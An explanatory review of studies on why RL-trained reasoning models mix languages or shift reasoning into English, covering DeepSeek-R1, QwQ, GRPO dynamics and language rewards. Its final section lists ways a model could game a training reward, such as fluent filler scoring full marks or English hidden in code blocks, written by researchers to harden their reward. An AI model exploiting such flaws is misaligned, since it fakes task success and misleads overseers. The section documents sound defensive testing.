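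R1's mixing in Chinese is harder to explain, since Chinese was one of the two target languages. But DeepSeek's reward measures the share of words in the target language. If tokens stand in for words, R1 scored about 0.996 on the Chinese problems in the count by Li and colleagues, against 0.992 for R1-Zero, even though R1 switched languages far more often. A reward based on the number of switches would have ranked R1 below R1-Zero.

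This doesn't fully explain the remaining English. In a group where every answer is correct, even a few English words can lead to a large negative advantage, so the first stage of reinforcement learning should have discouraged them on easy problems. Some may have survived because DeepSeek then retrained the base model on selected text. If its filter removed only long passages in another language, the retrained model would have learned to use single English terms from hundreds of thousands of examples. DeepSeek doesn't say how much foreign text a chain of thought could contain before the filter removed it.

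## QwQ and other English-Chinese models: whether mixing helps reasoning

DeepSeek's finding that its language reward slightly lowered performance led other researchers to ask whether mixing languages helps a model reason. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, solved fewer Chinese mathematics problems when it couldn't write English. They concluded that mixing is a deliberate strategy that improves accuracy, but they didn't show that mixing itself improves reasoning. Experiments on other models mostly fit a simpler explanation, that a model does better in whichever language it handles best for the problem at hand.

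### How often the Qwen models switch

When counting switches, Li and colleagues ignore digits, Greek letters, formulas, single letters, function names such as "sin", and short strings of capitals, which usually name points or triangles.

The Qwen series has a model from each stage of training, and Li and colleagues classify both QwQ models as trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The results on MATH500 with Chinese prompts follow.

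| Model | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens between switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (pretraining only) | 14.8% | 1.98 | 668 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (fine-tuning and human feedback) | 8.8% | 0.36 | 1,987 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 217 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 6.20 | 586 |

With English prompts, the first two models never switched and the QwQ models did so on about one problem in 200.

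Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and human feedback suppress mixing and that reinforcement learning on answers then triggers it. The Preview switched languages much more than the Instruct model, and length explains only part of the difference. The Preview's Chinese answers were a little over twice as long, but it also switched about nine times as often per token.

The later QwQ-32B fits this account less well. It switched about as often per token as Qwen2.5-32B, which had no training after pretraining. It also switched in fewer answers, but about 21 times on each problem where it switched at all, against 9 for the Preview. Li and colleagues suspect that the Qwen team added a language constraint to the later model. They call their claim about reinforcement learning preliminary because the QwQ models also went through other stages of training, any of which could have affected the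 mixing.

### Four patterns of switching

Li and colleagues found four patterns of language mixing in the Preview's answers. The most common is a switch for a word or short phrase, as in "the ratio of 相似 triangles", where 相似 means "similar". They suggest that such switches save tokens or avoid ambiguity. For example, "undefined" takes one token in English, while its two usual Chinese equivalents take two tokens each, and one of them can also mean "meaningless".

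The model also uses English for technical terms in Chinese sentences, such as "Pythagorean identity" or "polynomial long division". In a third pattern, it uses stock English phrases to organise its reasoning, such as "wait a minute" before a Chinese sentence or "Final Answer" at the end of a Chinese solution. In the fourth, the model gets stuck and switches entirely to English, for example with "maybe I made a mistake in calculating the cross product". It often still fails to solve these problems.

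Switching languages to use an exact technical term could plausibly prevent a mistake. A switch to write "Final Answer" comes after the reasoning is over, so it can't prevent one, but it still raises the share of problems with at least one switch. Other switches have no obvious purpose. In one sample answer, the model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, an easy exercise, and switches to English several times for phrases like "positive y-axis".

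Longer answers contain slightly more language switches per token, and harder problems get longer answers. Li and colleagues interpret the extra switching as a strategy for difficult problems, but the same trend would appear if the prompt's language had less influence as the text grew longer.

### Why rewarding answers can increase mixing

Li and colleagues examined Tina-Open-RS1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints, to see how reinforcement learning might increase mixing. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (*Tina*, 2025) made it from the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, using GRPO with four answers per question and rewards for accuracy and format. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights. Li and colleagues gave several checkpoints English problems from MATH500 and compared the answers that mixed languages with those that didn't.

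| Training step | Share of answers that mixed | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.69 | (none) |

Up to step 800, mixed answers also scored above the average of their groups, so GRPO would have made mixing more common.

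Suppose a model writes eight answers to one question, four that mix English and Chinese and four in one language. Three of the mixed answers and two of the others are right. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.484, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong answer has one of −1.29. The mixed answers average (3 × 0.77 − 1.29)/4, or about +0.26, and the others average about −0.26. The update therefore favours the mixed answers, even though the reward doesn't depend on language.

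In general, the mean advantage of the mixed answers in a group is

$$\bar{A}_{\text{mixed}} = (1-p)\,\frac{q_{\text{mixed}}-q_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

where p is the share of answers that mix, the two q's are the shares of mixed and other answers that are right, and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.25/0.484, or 0.26. As long as the group contains both kinds of answer, the sign depends only on which kind is right more often. The same formula works for length, tone or a favourite phrase. Training pushes any trait that the reward ignores in the direction of its correlation with the reward. Once every answer has the trait, p is 1 and the push disappears, so a model that always mixes gets no signal to stop.

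The correlation could exist even if mixing didn't help. If a model learned a useful method mainly from Chinese textbooks, answers that use the method will tend to be right and to contain Chinese. Training will then reinforce the Chinese words along with the method.

The Tina results support this mechanism, but the samples are small. The figures are consistent with 128 answers per checkpoint, each marked right or wrong. If so, only 18 answers at step 1,200 stayed in one language, and one fewer correct answer among them would remove the reversal at that step. Some of the other gaps could also be partly due to chance.

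A quarter of the answers to English problems mixed languages before this training began, which is surprising because larger distilled DeepSeek models never switched on English problems in the comparison of training stages. The small model may be less consistent. Comparing several answers to one question also requires sampling, which produces words that greedy decoding would not. Wang and colleagues also report that in most of their runs the format reward peaked or became unstable partway through, at about the point where accuracy was best. Some of the later mixing may therefore be part of a general loss of consistency in the model's output.

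### Blocking English in Chinese answers

A correlation can explain why training increases mixing, but only an experiment that changes the mixing can show whether it helps. Li and colleagues did this with constrained decoding, which blocks some tokens while the model writes. For Chinese prompts, they blocked English tokens outside mathematics, so the Preview had to reason in Chinese.

Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, from 90.6% to about 85%. A paired test comparing the two results on each problem gave p = 0.0017, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The model almost never switched languages on English prompts, so blocking Chinese could change little there.

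The result was the opposite on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, where the model did better when it could write only Chinese. Each question is worth 0.85 percentage points, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from MATH500. Li and colleagues suggest that the model is better at these problems in Chinese but still habitually switches to English.

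The unrestricted scores fit that suggestion. On Gaokao Cloze the model scored 87.7% with Chinese prompts and 84.3% with English ones, while on MATH500 it scored 90.6% with Chinese prompts and 92.6% with English ones. Blocking English lowered the score on MATH500, where English prompts worked better, and raised it on Gaokao Cloze, where Chinese prompts worked better. Two datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that the model benefits from being able to use the better language for the problem, and that mixing is one way to do so.

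The method also has a problem, because blocking English could lower accuracy even if English has no advantage for the reasoning itself. Suppose that at some point in a Chinese solution the model gives an English word a 90% chance and the best Chinese word 4%. With English blocked, it has to write the Chinese word and continue from a sentence it would rarely have written. Reinforcement learning gave it little practice at finishing such sentences correctly, so accuracy could fall if this happens several times in a solution.

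Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hard constraint may lower performance in this way. Their software may also have blocked some mathematics by accident, because during generation it detected mathematics by the opening bracket, and the Preview sometimes wrote formulas without brackets.

The 5.6-point loss shows that this model, as trained, did better on these problems when it could use English. It doesn't show that a model trained to reason in Chinese from the start would do worse than one trained to mix languages. DeepSeek's small experiment with its language reward comes closer to testing that, because it used training, not token blocking, to encourage the model to stay in one language. Mathematics scores in that experiment stayed about the same.

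A useful control would block equally likely Chinese words that have close synonyms in Chinese. If accuracy fell as much, the cause would be the blocking itself. The gain on Gaokao Cloze, if real, shows that blocking doesn't always do net harm, but blocking itself could still account for part of the loss on MATH500.

### Testing one switch at a time

Li and colleagues also ran a lighter intervention that changed the language at a single point. They blocked a switch the model would have made, then let the model finish the answer. They also forced switches where both a Chinese and an English word were likely. They counted a switch as beneficial if the answer was right with it and wrong without it, harmful if the reverse was true, and neutral otherwise.

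Of the 2,670 switches labelled this way on Gaokao Cloze, about 76% were neutral (they made no difference to the answer), 14% were beneficial and 10% were harmful. These counts are better evidence about individual switches than results from a ban on English throughout, because a single restriction takes the model much less far from its usual text.

Even these counts need a baseline, because changing one word early in a long solution can change everything after it, and the final answer may flip for reasons unrelated to language. Replacing a Chinese word with a Chinese synonym at the same points would show how often that happens. The switches also came from only 118 problems, with many from the same problem, so the small excess of beneficial switches may not be reliable.

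Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small neural network that takes the model's internal activations as input, to predict which switches would help or harm. During decoding, the probe could block a switch it rated harmful or force one it rated beneficial. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze, averaged over five random training-test splits. About two-thirds of the probe's interventions on Gaokao Cloze promoted English, so it did more than keep the model in its stronger language.

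If predictions of this kind are accurate, some switches have real effects on reasoning that are regular enough for a program to learn. But the gains are tiny. Each test set held about a fifth of the problems, or roughly 24 from Gaokao Cloze, so a gain of 2.92 points there is less than one extra problem solved per test set. On the 2024 AIME, the best gain was one problem.

Li and colleagues also scored the probe's decisions directly, adding a point for each one that should help and subtracting one for each that should hurt. On Gaokao Cloze, the dataset with the larger of the two accuracy gains, the average was effectively zero (0.00014 per decision, with a standard deviation of 0.0040 across divisions). The probe experiment therefore gives only weak support to the claim that well-placed mixing improves reasoning.

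### Restricting the script in other models

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of models and languages in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*. For part of this work, they used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver works out who is who. The puzzles came in six languages and seven levels of difficulty, from two characters to eight. They also used multiple-choice questions from 18 subjects in 15 languages.

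The study used fastText to label the language of each line and measured how evenly the reasoning was spread over languages. Models mixed languages more on harder questions, and more in science and mathematics than in other subjects. They mixed most when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and their final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question.

To test the effect on accuracy, Wang and colleagues restricted which scripts three distilled DeepSeek models could use in their reasoning, but not in their final answers. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models on the puzzles. "Han" means Chinese characters.

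| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Own script | Latin only | Han only | Latin and Han |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% | 82% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% | 71% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% | 66% |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% | 57% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% | 45% |

The Chinese row is the closest match to the experiment on QwQ-32B-Preview. Restricting the reasoning to Chinese characters lowered the distilled models' scores by about one point, compared with 5.6 for the Preview. They probably lost less because they used less English to begin with. Li and colleagues found that one of the three switched languages on about a fifth of Chinese problems, while the Preview did so on more than three-quarters. This suggests that the loss from blocking a language depends on how much a model has come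 to rely on it, whether or not that reliance improved its reasoning.

For Hindi and Japanese, the models did much better when they reasoned only in Latin script, which in practice probably means mostly English. Allowing Chinese characters as well didn't help. In every row of the table, the combination scored at most one point higher than the better of the two scripts alone, and for Japanese it scored eight points lower. If mixing were useful in itself, letting the models combine their two strongest languages should have raised their scores. One result outside the table is an exception. On Arabic puzzles, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% with Arabic and Chinese characters together and only 49% with Latin script alone, but the other two models showed no similar gap.

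Restricting a model's script only roughly restricts its language. A model limited to Latin script on a French puzzle can still use English, so the French result doesn't show whether mixing French and English helps. Like any token blocking, the restriction can also force models to write text they almost never produce, which may partly explain the 5% for Hindi in its own script.

### What happens inside the models

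Wang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models with a method called the logit lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces a prediction. The logit lens converts an earlier layer's state into a prediction too, which gives some idea of the words the model is tending towards at that point.

When the largest distilled model worked on Hindi puzzles, these intermediate predictions were mostly in Latin script, and Hindi script appeared only in the final layers. On harder puzzles, the share of Latin script rose in both the intermediate layers and the written reasoning. The correlation between these two shares ranged from 0.72 to nearly 1 across the three models for Arabic and Hindi. Wang and colleagues conclude that mixing reflects the models' internal preference for certain scripts.

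This is a plausible explanation of where the second language comes from. If much of the processing already favours English, an English word in the text doesn't need a special purpose to explain it. But each correlation covers only seven levels of difficulty, and two quantities that both rise with difficulty will correlate strongly over seven points whether or not one causes the other. The experiment also didn't test whether changing the internal states would change the written language.

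### When mixed answers are wrong more often

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) concluded, contrary to Li and colleagues, that language mixing significantly reduces reasoning ability, and they recommended a penalty for it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles, all in English, with rewards for the answer and the format. Responses that contained certain words from other languages generally scored lower than those that didn't.

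The comparison pools answers to puzzles with three to seven characters, so difficulty may explain the result. Models mix languages more on harder puzzles and also get more of them wrong. The invented figures below show how this could make mixing look harmful even when mixed-language answers are more often correct at each level of difficulty.

| Puzzles | Mixed answers right | Other answers right |
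|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Hard | 20 of 50 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| All | 29 of 60 (48%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |

In this example, mixed answers do better on both easy and hard puzzles but worse overall, because most of them are answers to hard puzzles. GRPO avoids this error by comparing only answers to the same question. Xie and colleagues used a different algorithm, REINFORCE++, but on average its effect on a trait also depends on how answers to the same question differ.

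Pooling may have misled them. In their own training run, Chinese words became more common in the responses over the first 1,800 steps, although every puzzle was in English. If responses containing Chinese had been wrong more often than other responses to the same puzzle, training should have made Chinese less common. They call the increase curious and suggest that some Chinese tokens may put the model into internal states that are "favorable" under the reward. The increase could also be chance, or Chinese words may have tended to appear alongside some other useful habit.

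Chinese words may also be a symptom of a model's difficulty with a problem rather than the cause. Xie and colleagues found that responses containing "recheck" scored lower too, which they explain as the word signaling uncertainty about the answer. The same explanation would fit Chinese words.

*x1* (2026) trained a model to adapt its thinking language to the question, then compared its responses with the starting model's responses to the same questions. On translated AIME problems, the net benefit was 0.85% where mixing had increased and 0.11% where it had decreased. On easier school problems, the figures were 0.26% and 0.21%. These differences favour mixing, but they are small, and the training also changed other things about the responses.

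### Teaching models to mix

Fine-tuning avoids the problem with blocked tokens because it trains the model on the kind of text it will write. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained models to answer Korean questions with reasoning in English only, in Korean only, or in a mixture. The mixed reasoning was mostly English but kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean. Both models in the comparison, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, scored higher with mixed reasoning than with either language alone.

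This is better evidence that mixing helps than the blocking experiments are, though only for a narrow kind of mixing. Keeping a Korean term in its original form avoids a translation that could lose information, while the reasoning itself stays in English. The result lends some support to the idea that single-word switches can be useful. It is not evidence that switching between languages more generally helps, or that the mixing produced by reinforcement learning does.

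Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, tried to separate helpful from unhelpful mixing. They built the Code-Switched Reasoning corpus, with about 7,000 chains of thought from 15 models in 18 languages, and used it to measure how often a model switched, which language dominated, and whether the words in each language had the right meaning. They then fine-tuned three models in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, on six tasks.

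Across about 80,000 responses from the original and fine-tuned models, reasoning mainly in English had the strongest reported association with right answers. The odds of a right answer were about 50% higher than when the model reasoned mainly in the language of the question. An even balance between languages and accurate word choice were also associated with right answers. Frequent switching was associated with wrong answers, but the effect was small, and switching frequency had made no significant difference in the first corpus. These are correlations, adjusted for factors such as the model and the question. They are more consistent with a model that switches to English for long stretches than with one that alternates word by word.

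The fine-tuning was meant to test cause and effect. One task used mixed-language reasoning from a stronger model, and another used English reasoning with randomly chosen steps translated. If the placement of switches matters, the first should work better than the second. But neither task much changed how the models mixed languages, so the comparison can't show whether placement matters.

Training on ordinary translation into English, with no reasoning examples, had the broadest effect. It made switching less frequent and more accurate, and it raised accuracy on reasoning questions by 1.7 percentage points in the four languages with the least training data (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 3.11). Lin and Jurgens attribute part of this gain to better switching, using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate change. The estimate is valid only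 if nothing else affected both switching and accuracy. Translation practice may well have affected both, since a model that understands a Yoruba question better will probably translate its terms more accurately and answer it correctly more often.

### Which explanations survive

There is little evidence that mixing generally harms reasoning. That claim rests mainly on the pooled comparison in *Logic-RL*, and it is hard to reconcile with the finding that QwQ-32B-Preview did worse when it could not use English. The claim that mixing is a deliberate strategy is also overstated. A model that mixed strategically would switch languages where switching helps, but most of the switches on Gaokao Cloze changed nothing, and the model kept using English there even though it did better without it.

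Uneven ability across languages explains more of the results, including the gains from Latin script on Hindi puzzles, the advantage of reasoning mainly in English, and the opposite effects of blocking English on MATH500 and Gaokao Cloze. If a model often succeeds in its stronger language, training will reinforce that language, and the model can then start using it on problems where it doesn't help. The Korean experiment also indicates that a word from the weaker language can be worth keeping when translation might lose some of its meaning.

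It remains unclear how much accuracy a model would lose if it learned from the start to reason only in Chinese or only in English, the two languages these models know best. Li and colleagues ran their blocking experiments only on QwQ-32B-Preview because they had few other suitable models. Public ones such as DeepSeek-R1 had already been trained to stay in one language.

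## Korean, Greek and other languages: reasoning that moves into the dominant language

QwQ-32B-Preview wrote its Chinese solutions mostly in Chinese, but in cross-lingual collapse, reinforcement learning moves all of a model's reasoning into another language, usually English. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, tracked this change during training. One model in the paper almost completely stopped reasoning in Ukrainian, while another trained on the same problems continued to use it. A Greek study from August 2026 also rewarded a model for right answers, and the model kept reasoning in Greek. The outcome seems to depend on the starting model and the problems as well as the reward.

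### Training on translated arithmetic

Park and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian. They retranslated sentences that scored badly on an automatic quality measure and checked that the translations kept every number. They then trained small models with GRPO, one language at a time, using the same settings and a reward that depended only on the answer.

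The table covers OLMo-2-1B from the Allen Institute for AI, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each pair of figures gives the result on test problems in the training language, before and after training.

| Model | Training language | Accuracy | Words in that language | Accuracy in English before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Chinese | 25.5% → 59.8% | 75.8% → 0.3% | 70.8% |
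| OLMo | Korean | 6.6% → 46.5% | 93.7% → 14.3% | 70.8% |
| OLMo | Ukrainian | 7.4% → 45.2% | 75.8% → 0.3% | 70.8% |
| Llama | Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% | 80.1% |
| Llama | Korean | 46.8% → 61.3% | 90.5% → 82.4% | 80.1% |
| Llama | Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 97.9% → 0.3% | 80.2% |
| Qwen | Chinese | 62.1% → 63.4% | 92.3% → 92.9% | 73.9% |
| Qwen | Korean | 38.7% → 42.2% | 96.7% → 94.3% | 73.9% |
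| Qwen | Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% | 73.8% |

OLMo's word shares for Chinese and Ukrainian are identical, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. A larger OLMo model also ended at 0.3% in Chinese, so the collapse itself is probably real.

Llama still reasoned in Ukrainian at step 100, then switched abruptly to English between steps 100 and 250. Its accuracy rose sharply over the same steps. On one sample problem, it got the answer wrong when reasoning in Ukrainian at step 100 and right when reasoning in English at step 200.

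### Which languages collapsed

Park and colleagues conclude that the less pretraining text a model had in a language, the more readily it stops reasoning in that language. Llama fits this, since it kept nearly all its reasoning in Chinese, lost some in Korean and lost all in Ukrainian. The other two models fit it poorly. Qwen kept reasoning in Ukrainian, and OLMo, which was trained mostly on English text, stopped reasoning in Chinese as completely as in Ukrainian.

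The accuracy gap between English and the training language doesn't fully explain the results either. Before training, Llama was 33 points less accurate in Korean than in English and 26 points less accurate in Ukrainian, yet it abandoned Ukrainian, not Korean. Qwen kept Ukrainian despite a 39-point gap. OLMo had the widest gaps, 45 to 64 points, and moved towards English every time. Each row comes from a single run, so chance may account for some of the irregularity.

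Training on harder problems also led Qwen to largely stop reasoning in Korean. Park and colleagues added about 7,000 problems from SimpleRL-Zoo, a harder mathematics collection, to Qwen's Korean training set. After 1,000 steps, its reasoning on MATH500 was 69% Korean, compared with 88% when it was trained on GSM8K alone. After 2,000 steps, its reasoning was 2% Korean and its accuracy was 46.7%, compared with about 26% accuracy with GSM8K alone.

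Park and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on the same two sets with solutions translated into Korean. About 94% of the words this model wrote on MATH500 were Korean, so the problems themselves did not force the change. Its accuracy there was only 30.9%, much lower than that of the model that had moved to English.

The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, despite its greater size, ended with almost no Chinese or Korean after training in those languages, while Llama-3.1-8B kept more than 90% of its words in each. HyperCLOVA X, a 1.5-billion-parameter model built with a strong emphasis on Korean, also kept using Korean on GSM8K. Park and colleagues write that its share of Korean fell by 8.3 points on MATH500, but their table shows a rise of 0.3, so it is unclear whether Korean pretraining prevented the drift or only delayed it.

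Much of the accuracy that OLMo gained on Chinese problems came from ability it already had in English. Training on Chinese taught the 7-billion-parameter model some mathematics, but mainly taught it to treat Chinese problems the way it treated English ones. Park and colleagues gave it every test problem in both languages. The share of problems it solved in English but not in Chinese fell from 36% before the training to 10% afterwards. Its accuracy rose by about 34 percentage points on Chinese problems and about 7 on English ones.

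### How English takes over

Training can favour whole solutions in English in the same way that it can favour mixed ones, if they are right more often. Let p be the share of a model's attempts that reason in English, and let q_E and q_T be the chances that an attempt in English or in the target language is right. In the simple model of training as a contest between ways of responding, the change in p is

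$$\Delta p \;\propto\; p\,(1-p)\,(q_E-q_T)$$

When English attempts are rare, p is small and changes little at each step. The odds of English, p/(1 − p), grow by a constant factor per step. If they double every 20 steps, a model that uses English in 1% of attempts needs about 70 steps to reach 10% and another 127 to reach 90%. On a graph, this looks like a long flat stretch and then a sudden switch, much as in Llama's Ukrainian run. GRPO is more complicated than this formula because it rescales rewards within each group, but it pushes in the same direction.

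The target language has little chance to recover once English dominates. If only one attempt in a thousand is in Ukrainian, a group of 16 attempts includes a Ukrainian one about 1.6% of the time. In the other groups, training can't compare the two languages. The model also stops practicing reasoning in Ukrainian while its English reasoning keeps improving, so the accuracy gap may widen.

Park and colleagues illustrate the process with a Korean problem that the model solves correctly in both Korean and English, but two attempts that earn the same reward don't favor either language. For English to take over, the model must sometimes write a whole solution in English, and the share of English words doesn't show how often it does. A model with 1% English words might be using headings like "Step 1" in otherwise Ukrainian solutions, a pattern that Park and colleagues found in several models, while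 a model with 2% might be solving one problem in fifty entirely in English. GRPO can reinforce English reasoning only in a model that sometimes produces it, which may be why Qwen kept reasoning in Ukrainian despite a large accuracy gap.

Harder problems could affect either part of the formula. Models reason in English more often on harder problems, which raises p, and they may also gain more from using their stronger language then.

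### What a language reward restored, and at what cost

Park and colleagues repeated the Ukrainian run with Llama and tried three ways to keep its reasoning in Ukrainian. The proportion reward is DeepSeek's language score with a weight of 0.5. The threshold reward adds a flat 0.5 if at least half the words are Ukrainian and the response has more than ten words outside formulas. Filtering discards any attempt that is at least half English and samples again until the group is full, without changing the reward.

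| Training | Accuracy | Ukrainian words | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| With proportion reward | 62.5% | 81.6% | 16.4% |
| With threshold reward | 62.1% | 85.0% | 11.9% |
| With filtering | 63.8% | 88.0% | 13.0% |

All three methods prevented the collapse, but accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower than the 70.9% Llama reached by moving to English. Llama had started at 53.8%, so its Ukrainian reasoning still improved by 8 to 10 points, about half the gain it made by moving to English. Park and colleagues put the loss at up to about 30% of the gain in one passage, but it is larger by these figures. For a user who needs to read the reasoning in Ukrainian, the relevant comparison is with 53.8%, because the model that scored 70.9% no longer reasoned in Ukrainian.

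The filtering result helps explain what causes the loss, which DeepSeek's experiment left open. Unlike a language reward, filtering can't reinforce wrong answers for being in the right language, yet it reduced performance nearly as much. The main cause of the loss in Llama was therefore probably the missing English reasoning. However, all three comparisons rely on the same single run with no measure to control language, so an unusually good result in that run would inflate all three losses. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of nine base models, found only a small average gap between rewarding English reasoning and rewarding reasoning in another language.

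The weight of the bonus matters here, unlike in the groups where every answer was correct. An answer in Ukrainian receives an average reward of q_T plus the weight, and an answer in English receives q_E, so the reward favours Ukrainian only if the weight is larger than the accuracy gap. A weight of 0.5 was enough for Llama. It might have been too small for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, whose accuracy on Korean problems rose from 12.8% to 71.1% as it moved to English. DeepSeek gave its language score the same weight as correctness, which is at least as large as any possible accuracy gap.

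Multiplying the accuracy and language rewards avoids the need to choose a weight between them. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the language and script of the reasoning enter the reward as a factor. If that factor is zero for English, even a correct English solution gets no reward. A wrong answer also gets no reward just for being in Cantonese. Training with this reward began on GSM8K and then moved to a wider range of tasks. Both models learned to reason and answer in Cantonese, and the larger one scored within 1.2 points of an earlier checkpoint that had never reasoned in Cantonese.

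### Whether training can reverse the collapse

Park and colleagues call the collapse largely irreversible, based on one further experiment. They trained a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with GRPO on Korean GSM8K problems, hoping it would reason in Korean, but the Korean share of its reasoning fell steeply.

This is weak evidence of irreversibility. The distilled model still did a good deal of its reasoning in Korean when training began, so the experiment mostly repeated the collapse rather than trying to reverse it. The description also mentions no language reward, and under the proposed mechanism, training on answers alone should keep favouring English as long as English succeeds more often. A fairer test would start with the Llama model that had stopped reasoning in Ukrainian, fine-tune it on Ukrainian solutions, and then resume training with a language reward.

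### Teaching models to reason in Greek

The Greek study tested this kind of fine-tuning on models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Nvidia that did not reason in the user's language at all. Each model has 20 to 35 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active at a time. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 answered 5,156 Greek questions, and none of its chains of thought had at least 90% Greek letters. Very few were purely English, and most consisted of English sentences containing Greek words and phrases from the question.

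The researchers fine-tuned each model on matched examples, each pairing a Greek problem and its Greek solution with the English original and its English solution. They removed any solution that mixed languages. After fine-tuning, the models reasoned in Greek on 97% to 98% of Greek questions and in English on every English question. Qwen had switched languages about 16 times per 100 sentences before fine-tuning, and afterwards it did not switch at all.

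These models differ from the ones Park and colleagues saw collapse, but the result makes it less likely that such collapse is generally irreversible. A model that never reasons in a language by default may still be able to learn to do so from examples.

An earlier version of the training used only Greek solutions. The resulting Qwen model also reasoned in Greek on nearly every Greek question, but it followed none of the 1,000 requests to reason in English about them. After training on matched pairs, it followed 45% of such requests. The OpenAI model followed 63%. The two Nvidia models followed none, and the researchers could not identify why.

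Qwen's accuracy on the Greek questions fell from 80.6% to 73.7%. The researchers decline to interpret this drop, because changing only the random seed had moved accuracy by as much as 7.7 points in an earlier experiment. Part of the drop also comes from formatting, since the fine-tuned model omitted the requested answer line on 24% of questions. Among responses that included it, the gaps were much smaller, and mathematics scores were almost equal.

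### Four rewards for the same model

The researchers then trained the Greek-reasoning Qwen model with GRPO, expecting that a reward for correct answers might undo the effects of fine-tuning. Before training, they wrote down the rewards and the rules for judging the results. They carried out all four planned runs, each with a different reward but the same questions, question order, random seed and hardware.

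The basic reward covered correctness, the requested answer format, and finishing within the length limit. The second run added a reward for reasoning in the question's language, or in another language if the prompt asked for it. The third added a reward for obeying such requests. The remaining run used random numbers as rewards. Each run used 2,000 prompts with eight attempts at each and no KL penalty, so nothing explicitly held the model near its starting point.

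| Reward | Greek reasoning on Greek questions | Answer line missing | Obeyed requests for English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 98.0% | 24.1% | 44.8% |
| Random | 98.1% | 22.1% | 44.1% |
| Correctness, format and finishing | 98.2% | 2.5% | 48.8% |
| The same, plus language consistency | 98.0% | 5.6% | 45.9% |
| The same, plus obedience | 98.3% | 2.8% | 53.9% |

The model kept reasoning in Greek in every run, so the language consistency reward had no visible problem to correct. If the model reasons in Greek 98% of the time, all eight attempts at a Greek question will be in Greek in about 85% of groups, and all eight will then receive the same language reward.

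Rewarding obedience raised compliance with requests for English by 9 points. The researchers had decided in advance to call this behaviour trainable only if compliance rose by at least 15 points and reached at least 60%, so they describe it only as responsive to the reward. Accuracy rose by about 3.5 points in all three runs with useful rewards, which is less than the variation between seeds.

The run with random rewards helps separate the effects of the reward from those of the training procedure. Over many groups, random rewards should average out to no effect on the language, though chance scores in single groups can still disturb the model. If Greek reasoning had declined in this run, the cause would have been accumulated noise or a bias in the algorithm.

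The use of Greek did not decline under random rewards, so the updates themselves did not reduce it over a run of this length. The run with the basic reward was needed to test the effect of a useful reward. If that run had moved into English while the random run stayed in Greek, the researchers could have attributed the shift to the reward. The random run was more useful for studying the answer format. The share of responses missing an answer line hardly changed under random rewards but fell to 2.5% under the basic reward, so the model learned to include the line from the reward.

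### Attacking the reward before training

A model that finds a flaw in its reward can turn it into a lasting habit. The Greek researchers therefore wrote 28 attacks on their own reward and required it to pass all of them before training. Some were responses a model might produce to earn points without solving the problem:

- an answer line with no reasoning
- fluent Greek filler with no calculation, at normal length and at ten times that length
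- a long string of possible answers or numbers, in case the program that extracts the answer picks the right one
- English reasoning inside a code block, where the language check might ignore it
- a response that breaks off in the middle of a number

Other attacks tested number formats. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, so 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred. The researchers had found that their scoring program misread such numbers and marked some correct answers wrong. Others paired a response that followed a request for a certain language with one that did not, and checked that the second scored lower. The rest checked that unusual input did not crash the program.

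The attacks exposed three exploits in the draft reward. The researchers describe only one, in which the fluent Greek filler received full marks although it contained no calculation. In response, they withheld any reward for behaviour such as staying in Greek unless the reasoning contained an intermediate value other than the final answer. They chose not to set a minimum length because padding would satisfy it. As described, the new rule checks only that such a value is present, so filler with an irrelevant number might still pass.

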